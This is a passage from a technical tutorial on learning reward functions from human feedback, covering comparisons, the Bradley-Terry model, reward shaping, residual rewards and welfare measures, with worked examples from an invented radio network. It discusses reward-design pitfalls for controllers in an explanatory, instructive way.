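Liang and colleagues also tested the trained controller with less responsive occupants, lowering $p_{\max}$ from 1 to as little as 0.5. Temperature control stayed about the same, but the total cost fell slightly because it includes overrides, and these occupants made fewer of them. If the controller kept learning from such occupants, it would have less incentive to keep them comfortable.

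Real people have many reasons not to override. They may be asleep, unable to reach the thermostat, or convinced that changing the setting makes no difference. Liang and colleagues cite surveys in which 15 to 28% of occupants were dissatisfied with indoor conditions even though they could change the temperature setting. In a control room, there may be no overrides overnight simply because nobody was watching.

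Scores and critiques have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues describe research by Loftin and colleagues, who found that some trainers praise correct actions and usually stay silent after errors, while others mostly punish errors and usually stay silent after correct actions. Cederborg and colleagues changed what silence meant by telling trainers how the program would interpret it, and the program did well only when its interpretation matched the instructions.

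The safest default is to record silence as missing data. The engineer can give silence some weight when logs show that a person was present, saw the result and could have acted. It is better to add a "this is fine" button and occasionally ask people to choose between pressing it and complaining. COACH handles silence fairly safely because a missing signal leaves its policy unchanged.

### Stated weights

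With stated weights, the operator sets a number such as $\beta$ directly instead of using examples. The program treats this number as the exact rate at which the operator would trade one objective for another. Entering the number takes seconds, but working out the right value can be very difficult.

Mixed units make $\beta$ harder to choose. The formula in the heating study adds penalty points for discomfort to the cost of energy in dollars, so setting $\beta = 0.5$ does not necessarily make comfort and energy equally important. If the programmer switches from dollars to cents, the energy term becomes 100 times larger while $\beta$ stays at 0.5.

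Stated weights work best where an outside price exists, such as an electricity tariff. The engineer can also check them against other feedback. For example, a radio operator might say that a kilowatt-hour is worth one Mbit/s of total speed and then choose segment B over A. Since no weight on energy can rank B above A, the engineer can conclude that the formula lacks a term.

### A table for choosing

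One controller can learn from several forms of feedback. An engineer might collect overrides from the first day, ask for critiques when something goes wrong, and use comparisons only for questions about priorities.

| Form | Choose it when | Cost to the operator | Guard against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | One person can watch the controller act and judge each action | Low per score, but needs regular attention | Drifting scales, and a learning rule that does not match how the person scores |
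| Critiques | A few moments spoil an otherwise good segment | Moderate: the operator has to find the moment that caused the fault | Blame on the visible symptom instead of its cause |
| Comparisons | The question is one of priority, such as centre against outskirts | Moderate to high: two segments for one answer | Pairs with different demand, and hidden breaches of a limit |
| Directional corrections | The operator knows which way to go but not how far | Low per correction, but someone has to watch live | Early mistakes, and conditions in which nobody gave corrections |
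| Overrides | People already have a control that they use | Almost none | Counting silence as approval |
| Stated weights | An outside price or an agreed exchange rate exists | Seconds to enter, but hard to work out | Mixed units and missing terms |

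## Learning a reward from comparisons

A comparison records only which of two segments an operator preferred, but a controller needs a reward for every action. A reward model, usually a neural network, provides these rewards by predicting one from the state and action at each step. A program fits the model to the operators' answers, and the controller then trains on the predicted rewards.

### The training loop

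1. The controller runs, in a simulator or on the real system. The program stores every state and action and cuts the recording into segments of equal length.
2. The program chooses pairs of segments to show.
3. Operators pick the better segment in each pair, call the two equal, or say that they can't compare them.
4. The program adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the answers collected so far.
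5. The new reward model rescores the stored experience, replacing the rewards that an older version assigned.
6. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the controller to maximise the predicted rewards.
7. The changed controller produces new segments, and the loop starts again.

Christiano and colleagues trained the controller, asked people questions and fitted the reward in parallel, so training never had to pause for an answer. They asked most of their questions early. When the total number of steps the controller had taken doubled, the rate of questions fell by about half.

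They also tested collecting all the answers at the start instead of throughout training. A controller playing the table-tennis game Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Early segments come from a clumsy controller, so once it improves, it reaches situations that nobody has judged and can exploit the reward model's errors there.

### The formula and one update

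Let $\hat R(B)$ be the total of the predicted rewards over segment B. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns two such totals into the probability that a person prefers B to A:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{\hat R(B)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(B) - \hat R(A))}}$$

The probability is 50% when the totals are equal and approaches 100% as B's lead grows. In much the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

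The program measures the fit with the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer that the operator chose:

$$L = -\sum \bigl[\, y_B \log P(B \succ A) + y_A \log P(A \succ B) \,\bigr]$$

The sum runs over all pairs. If the operator picks B, $y_B$ is 1 and $y_A$ is 0. If they pick A, the values are reversed.

In the radio example, suppose the model gives segment B a total of 2 and segment A a total of 1. It then predicts B with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If the operator picks B, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the operator picks A, the loss is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$.

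The more surprising the answer, the larger the correction. If the program could adjust the two totals directly, with a step size of 0.5, each would move by half the probability the model had given the other answer. After a choice of B, the totals would become 2.13 and 0.87, and the predicted probability of B would rise to 0.78. After a choice of A, they would become 1.63 and 1.37, and that probability would drop to 0.57.

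The model calculates B's total by adding 3,600 predicted rewards, one for each second, all from the same network. Raising B's total therefore also raises the predicted reward at similar moments in other segments. This is how the model can use a few hundred answers to predict rewards in situations that no operator has seen.

For a tie, the program sets both $y_A$ and $y_B$ to 0.5. With totals of 2 and 1, the loss would be 0.81. The lowest loss for a tie is 0.69, when the totals are equal, so training on a tie pulls the totals together. People need a separate button for "can't compare", because that answer gives no evidence that the segments are equally good. Christiano and colleagues discarded those answers. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random, to allow for mistakes.

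### How long a segment should be

The reward model has to spread one answer about two hours of radio service over 7,200 seconds. If the total rewards differ by 1, the average difference per second is less than 0.0003, and the answer doesn't show which seconds mattered. The model can learn that only from many comparisons in which different things went well or badly.

Shorter clips would locate the cause more precisely, but they are harder to judge. Christiano and colleagues found that people needed some time just to understand what was happening in a very short clip. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Longer clips taught the model more per answer but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time was roughly proportional to clip length.

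An engineer could run the same test by timing operators as they compare segments of 5, 15 and 60 minutes. A radio segment also has to be long enough to show the consequences of decisions such as using too much of the power budget early in the hour.

### Choosing pairs on which models disagree

Operators' time is limited, so the program should choose comparisons whose answers will change the reward model. Christiano and colleagues fitted three models, each to a different random sample of the answers. They drew about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those for which the three models' predictions differed most.

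Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that an operator will prefer B to A, and all three give 0.5 for a second pair. The average is 0.5 in both cases. On the first pair, either answer will contradict a confident prediction from one of the models. On the second, an answer may change the models little because they all give the two options equal chances.

On some of the 2017 tasks, this method gave worse results than choosing pairs at random. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) compared it with random choice and with a rule that picks the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%. On a simulated four-legged robot, this method and the 50% rule both beat random choice, but on two simpler robots neither made much difference. Models may also disagree about unusual segments that the controller will rarely produce again. Including some random pairs is sensible,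 and they can also serve as a fair test of the model if the program leaves them out of the fitting.

### The results of 2017 and 2021

Christiano and colleagues first tried the loop on eight simulated robot tasks. Controllers trained with 700 human answers per task performed nearly as well as controllers trained on the true reward. Human answers were between half as useful and equally as useful as those of a scripted teacher, a program that answers comparisons from a known reward. On one robot, people did better than the script because they followed instructions to prefer segments in which the robot stood upright.

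The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human answers each, were more mixed. In a racing game, the controller outperformed one trained on the real score with a standard algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the controller never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The robot results with human answers come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the eight tasks.

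PEBBLE changed the loop in two ways. First, Lee and colleagues let the controller explore before asking anything, so that even the early segments would be worth comparing. During this phase the reward is

$$r^{\text{explore}}_t = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest of the states already visited. The controller earns more by reaching states unlike those it has seen.

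PEBBLE's second change was to rescore all stored experience whenever the reward model changed (step 5 above), so it could keep learning from old experience. The 2017 experiments used algorithms that train only on fresh experience, which avoids outdated rewards but wastes data.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with a scripted teacher on three simulated walking and running robots. With 1,400 answers, it performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. They also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer algorithm, but with 1,400 or 2,100 answers it performed worse than that algorithm trained on the true reward.

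The researchers then answered the questions themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, compared with 900 in the 2017 experiment. They found that a two-legged robot could get the maximum hand-written reward by walking on one leg, but 200 answers taught it to use both.

Rescoring suits infrastructure well, as long as the logs contain every measurement the reward model uses. Exploration is more dangerous, and no utility would let a controller seek out unfamiliar states on a live grid, so exploration has to happen in a simulator.

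### Learning from ten labelled pairs

Researchers have since tried to use even fewer answers by asking people to rank several segments at once and by reusing rewards from related tasks. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) start from ten labelled pairs and use them to label thousands more.

Their program uses an existing video model to measure how similar two clips look. It then matches labelled clips with unlabelled ones so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Suppose an operator preferred B to A, and the program has two new segments, X and Y. It has one unit of matching to distribute, half of it for each segment:

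| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

X mostly resembles A, and Y mostly resembles B. The program multiplies the two matches that support "Y is better" ($0.4 \times 0.4$) and subtracts the product of the two that support the opposite ($0.1 \times 0.1$), which gives 0.15. A perfect match would give 0.25, so the program divides by 0.25 to get a score of 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the program labels Y as better and uses the pair to fit the reward model. With more labelled pairs, it combines their scores.

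Luu and colleagues report better results than rival methods achieved with equally few labels. They used 10,000 pairs for simulated walking and running tasks and 50,000 for simulated robot arms. Scripted teachers supplied the original ten labels in these benchmarks.

A radio network has no natural video, so an engineer would need another measure of similarity. A poor measure would spread mistakes quickly, for example by applying an operator's answer about a football crowd to a flood.

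The method also works offline, where the controller learns from stored recordings without trying anything new. This makes it attractive for equipment that nobody may experiment on. However, recordings contain little evidence about actions that no earlier controller or operator took.

### What comparisons cannot determine

Even unlimited answers would leave some properties of the reward unknown. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two totals, so adding 5 to the reward at every step raises both totals equally and doesn't change the result.

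This is harmless if the controller runs forever or every run has the same length, but it matters when a run can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a controller loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so it earns most by getting there quickly. Adding two points to every step would leave all the comparisons unchanged, but the controller would now gain a point per step and avoid the goal. Conversely, in a simulated power grid where a blackout ends the run, a controller could improve its total by causing an early blackout if the fitted rewards happened to be negative at every step. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing early endings from their tasks.

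The scale of the reward is also hard to interpret. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best behaviour unchanged but makes the predicted choices more certain. If operators pick B over A 73% of the time, the fitted reward for B is about 1 higher than for A. If they pick B 95% of the time, the gap is about 2.9. The larger gap may mean that B is much better, or only that the operators answered more carefully. If everyone always picks B, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training needs an extra rule to limit the gap. An engineer therefore can't simply add a learned reward to an energy bill in dollars.

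Even perfectly consistent answers can lack information about risk. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning some points and losing 10. A consistent person prefers winning to the safe result and the safe result to losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the gamble loses half a point on average with the smaller prize and gains half a point with the larger one. To learn whether operators would accept a risk, the engineer has to ask about the risk itself, for example by having them compare two sets of ten evenings instead of two single evenings.

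### Do people judge results or decisions?

The formula assumes that people respond to the sum of rewards within a segment, which Knox and colleagues dispute. In a task with a reward of −1 per step, one segment might show two steps towards the goal and another might show two steps away from it. Both total −2, so the formula predicts a 50% chance of either choice, but most people would presumably pick the segment that moves towards the goal.

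Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this with regret, the expected return that the controller gave up by not choosing the best actions:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \bigl[\, V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \,\bigr]$$

$V^*$ and $Q^*$ are the same quantities as in COACH's advantage formula, but for the best possible policy instead of the controller's current one. A segment of two steps towards the goal has a regret of 0. A segment of two steps away has a regret of 4, since the controller wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. If the negative of the regret replaces the total in the Bradley-Terry formula, the segment towards the goal has a 98% chance of being chosen.

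The same difference can arise in the radio network. Take two 20-minute segments from the start of an hour, one at 110 W and the other at 90 W. The first delivers higher speeds, so it has the higher sum. But it leaves an average of only 95 W for the remaining 40 minutes, compared with 105 W after the second. An operator who knows that a football match is about to end may still judge the second to be the better decision.

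Regret also separates the quality of a decision from luck. If the controller acts as if the evening will be quiet and it happens to be, the decision scores well on summed reward, but an operator may still call it reckless.

Knox and colleagues tested their proposal by asking online workers to compare segments of a simulated delivery task on a small grid. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than the sum of rewards did, and controllers that learned from the choices with the regret formula tended to perform better. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one, while answers based on the sum do not guarantee this.

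Neither result settles whether regret or summed reward is the better model for infrastructure. Regret assumes that people recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely where people have less expertise. An operator who sees only hourly averages will probably have to judge results rather than decisions. The sum is also much easier to compute, because regret requires an estimate of the best possible policy each time the reward model changes.

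*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge the quality of decisions but the program assumes they add up rewards. In the ideal case, the fitted "reward" is zero for every best action and negative for all others, so maximising it still leads to the best actions. But it would mislead an engineer who read it as a measure of service, because a terrible hour would score the same as an easy one if the controller handled both perfectly.

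Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried instead to make people's answers fit the formula. They used the same kind of delivery task and first taught everyone the true reward. In one experiment, 39 people saw the sum of rewards next to each segment, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but the answers of both groups that saw them moved significantly towards the number shown. This was a proof of concept, since in practice the true reward is unknown.

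The next experiment used training instead of the numbers, with ten people in each group. Training on regret and training on sums both made people's answers fit the intended formula better, but only regret training led to better learned rewards. The rewards learned after training on sums did comparatively badly. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, only the habit of using sums carried over. They suspect that learning regret and then a new game was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had smaller effects, which were significant only for some formulas and settings.

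An engineer should at least decide whether operators are to judge the controller's results or its decisions, and word the question to match. "Which hour gave users better service?" is a question about results. To compare decisions, the engineer can ask "In which hour did the controller make better decisions, given what it knew?", but operators can answer this only if they also see the demand, the remaining power budget and the alternatives.

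### Methods without a reward model

Some methods learn a policy directly from comparisons. Contrastive preference learning, which is derived from the regret formula, makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones, without fitting a reward or estimating the best policy under it. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers rarely used direct methods until language models revived interest in them.

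Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, argue that fitting a reward to only a few comparisons is a weak point. On two simulated walking-robot tasks, they plotted the fitted rewards against the true ones. The fitted values bunched in the middle of the range, and controllers that relied on them scored far lower than those given the true reward.

Yang and colleagues' alternative starts with unlabeled recordings. The program learns from them which situations tend to follow each action, and it trains a family of policies, each corresponding to a list of a few hundred numbers, $z$. It then uses the comparisons only to find the $z$ that best fits the operators' choices. This search is much simpler than training a neural network because the loss has no misleading local minima. A second stage also adjusts the underlying networks. They report that the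 method beat rival offline methods on simulated robots, often with far fewer labels.

Without a reward model, the operator has no score to inspect. Kaufmann and colleagues list the ability to evaluate a reward model on its own among the advantages of having one. In the radio example, an engineer could raise the speed on the outskirts from 10 to 25 Mbit/s, keep everything else fixed, and check that the score goes up. The engineer could also rescore last year's logs to find hours that score highly but that operators remember as bad. With only a policy, the engineer has to run it and infer its trade-offs from its actions. Yang and colleagues' $z$ corresponds to a reward under certain assumptions, but that reward is built from unnamed learned features.

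People may have to justify an infrastructure controller's behaviour to a regulator, so a readable reward model could be worth some loss of performance. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the neural network with a reward tree, a set of yes-or-no rules in which each branch ends in a number. Engineers chose 30 measurements, such as altitude and distance to another aircraft. The program used the comparisons to estimate a total score for each simulated flight, then grew a tree whose rewards added up to roughly those totals.

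On three flying tasks, the reward trees were competitive with neural networks, although scripted teachers rather than people judged all the comparisons. A tree for the radio network might contain the rule "if the outskirts get less than 15 Mbit/s between 6 and 10 pm, the reward is −3", and an operator who disagreed with the 15 Mbit/s threshold could point to it.

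## Adding feedback to an existing reward

Most infrastructure controllers already have a measured reward, such as energy saved or vehicles served. An engineer may want to keep this reward and use operators' judgement only to speed up learning or to add what it leaves out. Reward shaping, the oldest way to do this, adds a term to the reward at each step.

### A bonus that backfires

Suppose the invented radio network can put cells to sleep at night. Once a minute, the controller decides whether a quiet cell sleeps or stays awake, and the measured reward is 0.2 points for each minute the cell sleeps. The controller learns slowly, so the engineer takes an operator's advice and adds a bonus of 1 point each time the controller puts the cell to sleep.

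A controller that switches the cell off once and leaves it off earns $60 \times 0.2 + 1 = 13$ points in an hour. One that switches it off and on in alternate minutes earns $30 \times 0.2 + 30 = 36$ points, although it saves only half as much energy. Each extra cycle loses one minute of sleep, worth 0.2 points, so any bonus above 0.2 points per switch-off gives repeated switching the higher score.

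*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the learning program for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Giving the bonus for every minute asleep would stop the switching, but a minute of sleep would then earn 1.2 points instead of 0.2. The controller might leave the cell asleep when customers need it.

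### Why the terms cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids both problems. The engineer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which expresses how promising that state is. When the system moves from $s$ to $s'$, the added term is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Along a path through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the added terms, discounted like any other reward, come to

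$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the one in the second, and the same happens at every later state. After $T$ steps only the two ends remain:

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Over a long run, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero, which leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The controller cannot choose its starting state, so the added terms change every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The ranking of actions in each state also stays the same, because the expected return $Q(s,a)$ becomes $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ and $\Phi(s)$ does not depend on the action.

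For the sleeping cell, let the potential be 1 when it is asleep and 0 when it is awake. With $\gamma = 0.99$, switching the cell off adds 0.99 to the reward. Switching it on a minute later subtracts 1, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the cycle adds nothing. The table shows undiscounted totals for an hour that starts with the cell awake.

| Behaviour | Measured reward | With the bonus for switching off | With the potential |
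|---|---|---|---|
| Stay awake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sleep all hour | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Switch every minute | 6 | 36 | 6 |

The last column also sets the potential to zero when the hour ends. Otherwise, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ would remain in the total reward for a short run. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 60 steps, that term adds 0.55 points, so the controller could learn to put the cell to sleep in the last minute regardless of demand.

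Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the system, only a potential difference is sure to preserve the best policies. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular network. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task, but an engineer has to know how the network responds to each action to use that result.

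The proof assumes a fixed potential, but a potential fitted to operators' feedback changes as new answers arrive. Bahrpeyma (2026) reports in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that later work extended the result to potentials that vary over time. The terms still cancel if the program uses the same value for a state when the system enters and leaves it. If the program values the sleep state at 1 when the cell enters it and at an updated 0.5 when the cell wakes, that cycle earns about half a point. Bahrpeyma finds little theory on how changing bonuses interact with neural networks and stored experience, so this detail is worth testing.

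### A better starting guess

If a potential does not change the goal, its only use is to help the controller find a good policy sooner. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping with a potential produces the same updates as using that potential as the initial estimate of future reward. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state under the best policy. Nobody knows that value in advance, but an experienced operator may be able to estimate it roughly.

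The engineer should therefore ask operators to rate situations rather than actions. Halfway through an hour, a radio network with 3,500 watt-minutes left in its licensed power budget is in a better position than one with 2,700, especially if a football match is about to end. A potential based on these ratings gives the controller credit as soon as it saves power, instead of half an hour later when the crowd starts making calls.

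A traffic study suggests how much the form of a reward can matter even when the goal stays the same. Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, trained controllers for one simulated junction on several hand-written rewards. One reward was minus the current waiting time. Another was the drop in waiting time since the previous step. If $w$ is the waiting time before a step and $w'$ the waiting time after it, then

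$$-(1-\gamma)w' + [\,w - \gamma w'\,] = w - w'$$

The first term on the left is the first reward, scaled down. The bracket is a shaping term with the potential $-w$. The two rewards therefore have the same best policy, apart from effects at the end of a run. Yet the average waiting time was 320.1 seconds with the first reward and 4.4 seconds with the second. Each figure averages only three training runs, and the smaller numbers in the second reward may also have made learning more stable.

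Mundane and colleagues propose rewarding the average speed of vehicles, which changes the goal. Compared with rewarding the drop in waiting time, this cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 12% but raised the waiting time to 16.7 seconds.

### Feedback that changes the goal

Operators often want the controller to pursue a goal other than the measured reward. In the running example, that reward is total speed, so segment A, with 70 Mbit/s, beats segment B, with 65. A potential built from operators' ratings will leave the controller aiming for A, however highly they rate good service in the outskirts. If the engineer instead adds 6 points directly to the reward for any hour in which the outskirts average at least 20 Mbit/s, B beats A by 71 to 70.

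That change is intended, but the loop in which the controller moves capacity back and forth to collect an operator's points changes the goal by accident. A program handles both kinds of score the same way. Adding a language model's score to the reward of a power-flow controller carries the same risk, because that score is not potential-based either.

Researchers on self-driving cars often failed to separate guidance from goals. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the rewards in 19 publications and judged that 13 included shaping, such as points for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Staying centred and keeping to one lane are usually good habits, but a car may need to change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. They examined eight of the 13 publications closely and found that none explained which part of the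 reward was guidance and which was the goal, or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

They then tested nine rewards by comparing the scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that never leaves its parking space. Seven gave the crash the higher score. The other two did better, but even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the estimated rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States and still score as acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

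These findings cover research published up to about 2020. In 2024, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* still found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards beyond the manual checks by Knox and colleagues, some of which it called impractical for complex traffic. But the crash test transfers easily to infrastructure. An engineer can list pairs of outcomes that every operator would rank the same way, such as a brief slowdown and a blackout, and calculate which outcome in each pair the full reward scores higher.

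### Using feedback to choose actions

Feedback can also stay out of the reward altogether. A program learns the value of each action from the measured reward alone and consults the feedback only when it selects an action. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, compared three methods of this kind with reward shaping:

- Action biasing adds a bonus or penalty to the learned value of an action while the program is choosing.
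- Control sharing sometimes hands the choice to the feedback and otherwise follows the learned values.
- Advise, their own method for critiques, multiplies the feedback's probabilities by the learned ones.

They tested all four on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man on a 5×5 grid and Frogger on a 4×4 grid. A program supplied "right" and "wrong" labels in place of a person. The table shows the gain in total reward over 300 games compared with learning without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible. "Patchy" feedback labels half of the actions and gets 80% of those labels right.

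| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, patchy feedback | Frogger, patchy feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise learned fastest from perfect feedback, while action biasing did better in one of the two cases with patchy feedback. The figures make reward shaping look better than it was, because it could get stuck in endless loops when feedback was rare or wrong. In Pac-Man, for example, the character moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near. In Frogger, Griffith and colleagues had to reduce the human reward to 1 to prevent such loops.

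The other three methods also need more tuning than Advise. Each requires setting either the size of the human reward or a weight that rises with every label and decays between labels. When Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a 6×6 grid and kept the old settings, those methods barely helped, but Advise remained useful. Advise needs only an estimate of how often the labels are right. When 80% of the labels were right, an estimate of 55% made it ignore nearly all the feedback. An estimate of 100% sped up learning in these games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating can lead to a worse policy when labels are rare.

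The simulated teacher always judged actions by the game's own goal, so the experiment shows how feedback speeds up learning but not what happens when operators want something else. The formula gives some idea of what would happen then. Suppose only one of two actions can be best and labels are right 80% of the time. If an action has a 1% probability of being best based on the controller's experience, two "right" labels raise that to 14% and four raise it to 72%. Enough labels can therefore override what the controller has learned, but only in the states that people labelled.

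That last restriction is a problem for infrastructure, where exactly the same measurements rarely occur twice. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, replaced the table of labels with a neural network that applies the labels to similar states. In simulation, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

### Learning only the correction

When the measured reward is nearly right, a program can keep it and learn what is missing. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write the full reward as

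$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'(s,a,r^0(s,a))$$

where $r^0$ is the known reward and $r'$ is a correction that a neural network learns from comparisons. The program puts the totals of $\hat r$ into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts only $r'$. It also rescales $r^0$ by its usual variation and keeps $r'$ between −1 and 1.

This bound limits how far operators can change the goal. Suppose total speed in the radio network has a standard deviation of 10 Mbit/s from second to second. After rescaling, A's lead of 5 Mbit/s over B becomes an average of 0.5 points per step. The correction can shift the gap by up to 2 points, so it can put B ahead. If the standard deviation were only 2 Mbit/s, the lead would be 2.5 points and no correction could reverse it.

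In most of the experiments, a scripted teacher compared segments of simulated robots' behavior. On two tasks, controllers trained only on the known reward succeeded in at most 60% of attempts, and adding the correction raised this to 100%. The known reward also limited the effect of the teacher's mistakes. When 10% of the teacher's answers were wrong, controllers trained on a hand-written reward with a correction pressed a button in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 16.0% for controllers whose whole reward was learned from comparisons. With 15% wrong, the figures fell to 46.0% and 2.3%.

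Cao and colleagues even reversed the sign of the known reward, and the controller still learned the task. So a correction can override a bad reward, but consistently mistaken answers might also override a good one.

Five volunteers then answered 400 comparisons of a simulated arm opening a window. The controller with a known reward learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, which learns its entire reward from comparisons. However, the screen showed each segment's total reward above its clip. Since such numbers shifted people's answers in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments, the volunteers' choices may not have been fully independent.

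The hardest of three tasks on a real robot arm was to pick up a block and carry it to a target. After 800,000 training steps in simulation, the controller with a known reward succeeded in 95% of attempts, and PEBBLE succeeded in none. The gap was five percentage points on each of the two easier tasks. A script supplied the comparisons for all three tasks.

### Choosing a method and fading it out

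Before choosing, the engineer should check whether the measured reward ranks a few dozen pairs of segments as operators do.

1. If it does but learning is slow, operators can rate situations and the engineer can turn the ratings into a potential.
2. If operators can only judge actions, their feedback should influence the choice of action and then fade.
3. If the reward ranks segments wrongly, the program should learn a correction and keep it. Fading it out would return the controller to the old goal, and A would beat B again.
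4. If the disagreement concerns a legal limit, none of these methods is enough, and neither is a penalty for breaches on its own.

For the second case, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes a method for people who cannot express their advice as a potential. The program learns two values for each action, $Q$ from the measured reward and $H$ from the advice. It chooses the action with the highest $Q + \xi H$, and the weight $\xi$ falls from 1 to 0. Suppose $Q$ is 10 for putting a cell to sleep and 9 for keeping it awake, while $H$ is 0 for putting it to sleep and 3 for keeping it awake. The program keeps the cell awake until $\xi$ drops below one third, then puts it to sleep because the difference in measured reward outweighs the advice.

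*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fixed schedule for $\xi$ wastes training time on bad advice and may drop good advice too soon. The schedule also has to suit the size of the task, as Griffith and colleagues' larger Frogger grid shows.

It is more reliable to test the controller regularly in simulation with $\xi$ set to zero and score it on the measured reward alone. If it does as well without the advice as with it, the engineer can halve the weight. If it does better without the advice, the advice is probably wrong and the engineer should set the weight to zero at once. Training should then continue for a while on the measured reward alone, because the controller may have rarely tried the actions that the advice discouraged.

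## Setting the balance between fairness, energy and service

Once an operator has chosen segment B over segment A, a program can learn to rank B higher. The engineer still has to choose the formula that combines several users' results into one score, because that formula determines what the controller does in hours no operator has judged. Economists call this formula a welfare function. In the running example, the users are the two areas of the radio network, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are their speeds.

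### Five measures

- The weighted sum, $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$, multiplies each user's speed by a fixed weight. Equal weights of 1 give the total speed.
- The worst-off measure, $\min_i x_i$, is the speed of the slowest user.
- Jain's index, a common measure of equality in networking, is $(\sum_i x_i)^2 / (n \sum_i x_i^2)$. It equals 1 when all users get the same speed and $1/n$ when one user gets everything.
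- The sum of logarithms, $\sum_i \ln x_i$, scores proportional gains, so going from 10 to 20 Mbit/s adds as much as going from 30 to 60.
- The generalised Gini function sorts the users from slowest to fastest and gives the slowest the largest weight. It is $\sum_i \omega_i x_{(i)}$, where $x_{(1)}$ is the lowest speed and $\omega_1 > \omega_2 > \dots > \omega_n > 0$.

The table applies them to the three segments, with Gini weights of 2/3 for the slower area and 1/3 for the faster one.

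| Measure | A (60 and 10) | B (40 and 25) | C (55 and 12) | Higher of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total speed | 70 | 65 | 67 | A |
| Worst-off area | 10 | 25 | 12 | B |
| Jain's index | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.71 | B |
| Sum of logarithms | 6.40 | 6.91 | 6.49 | B |
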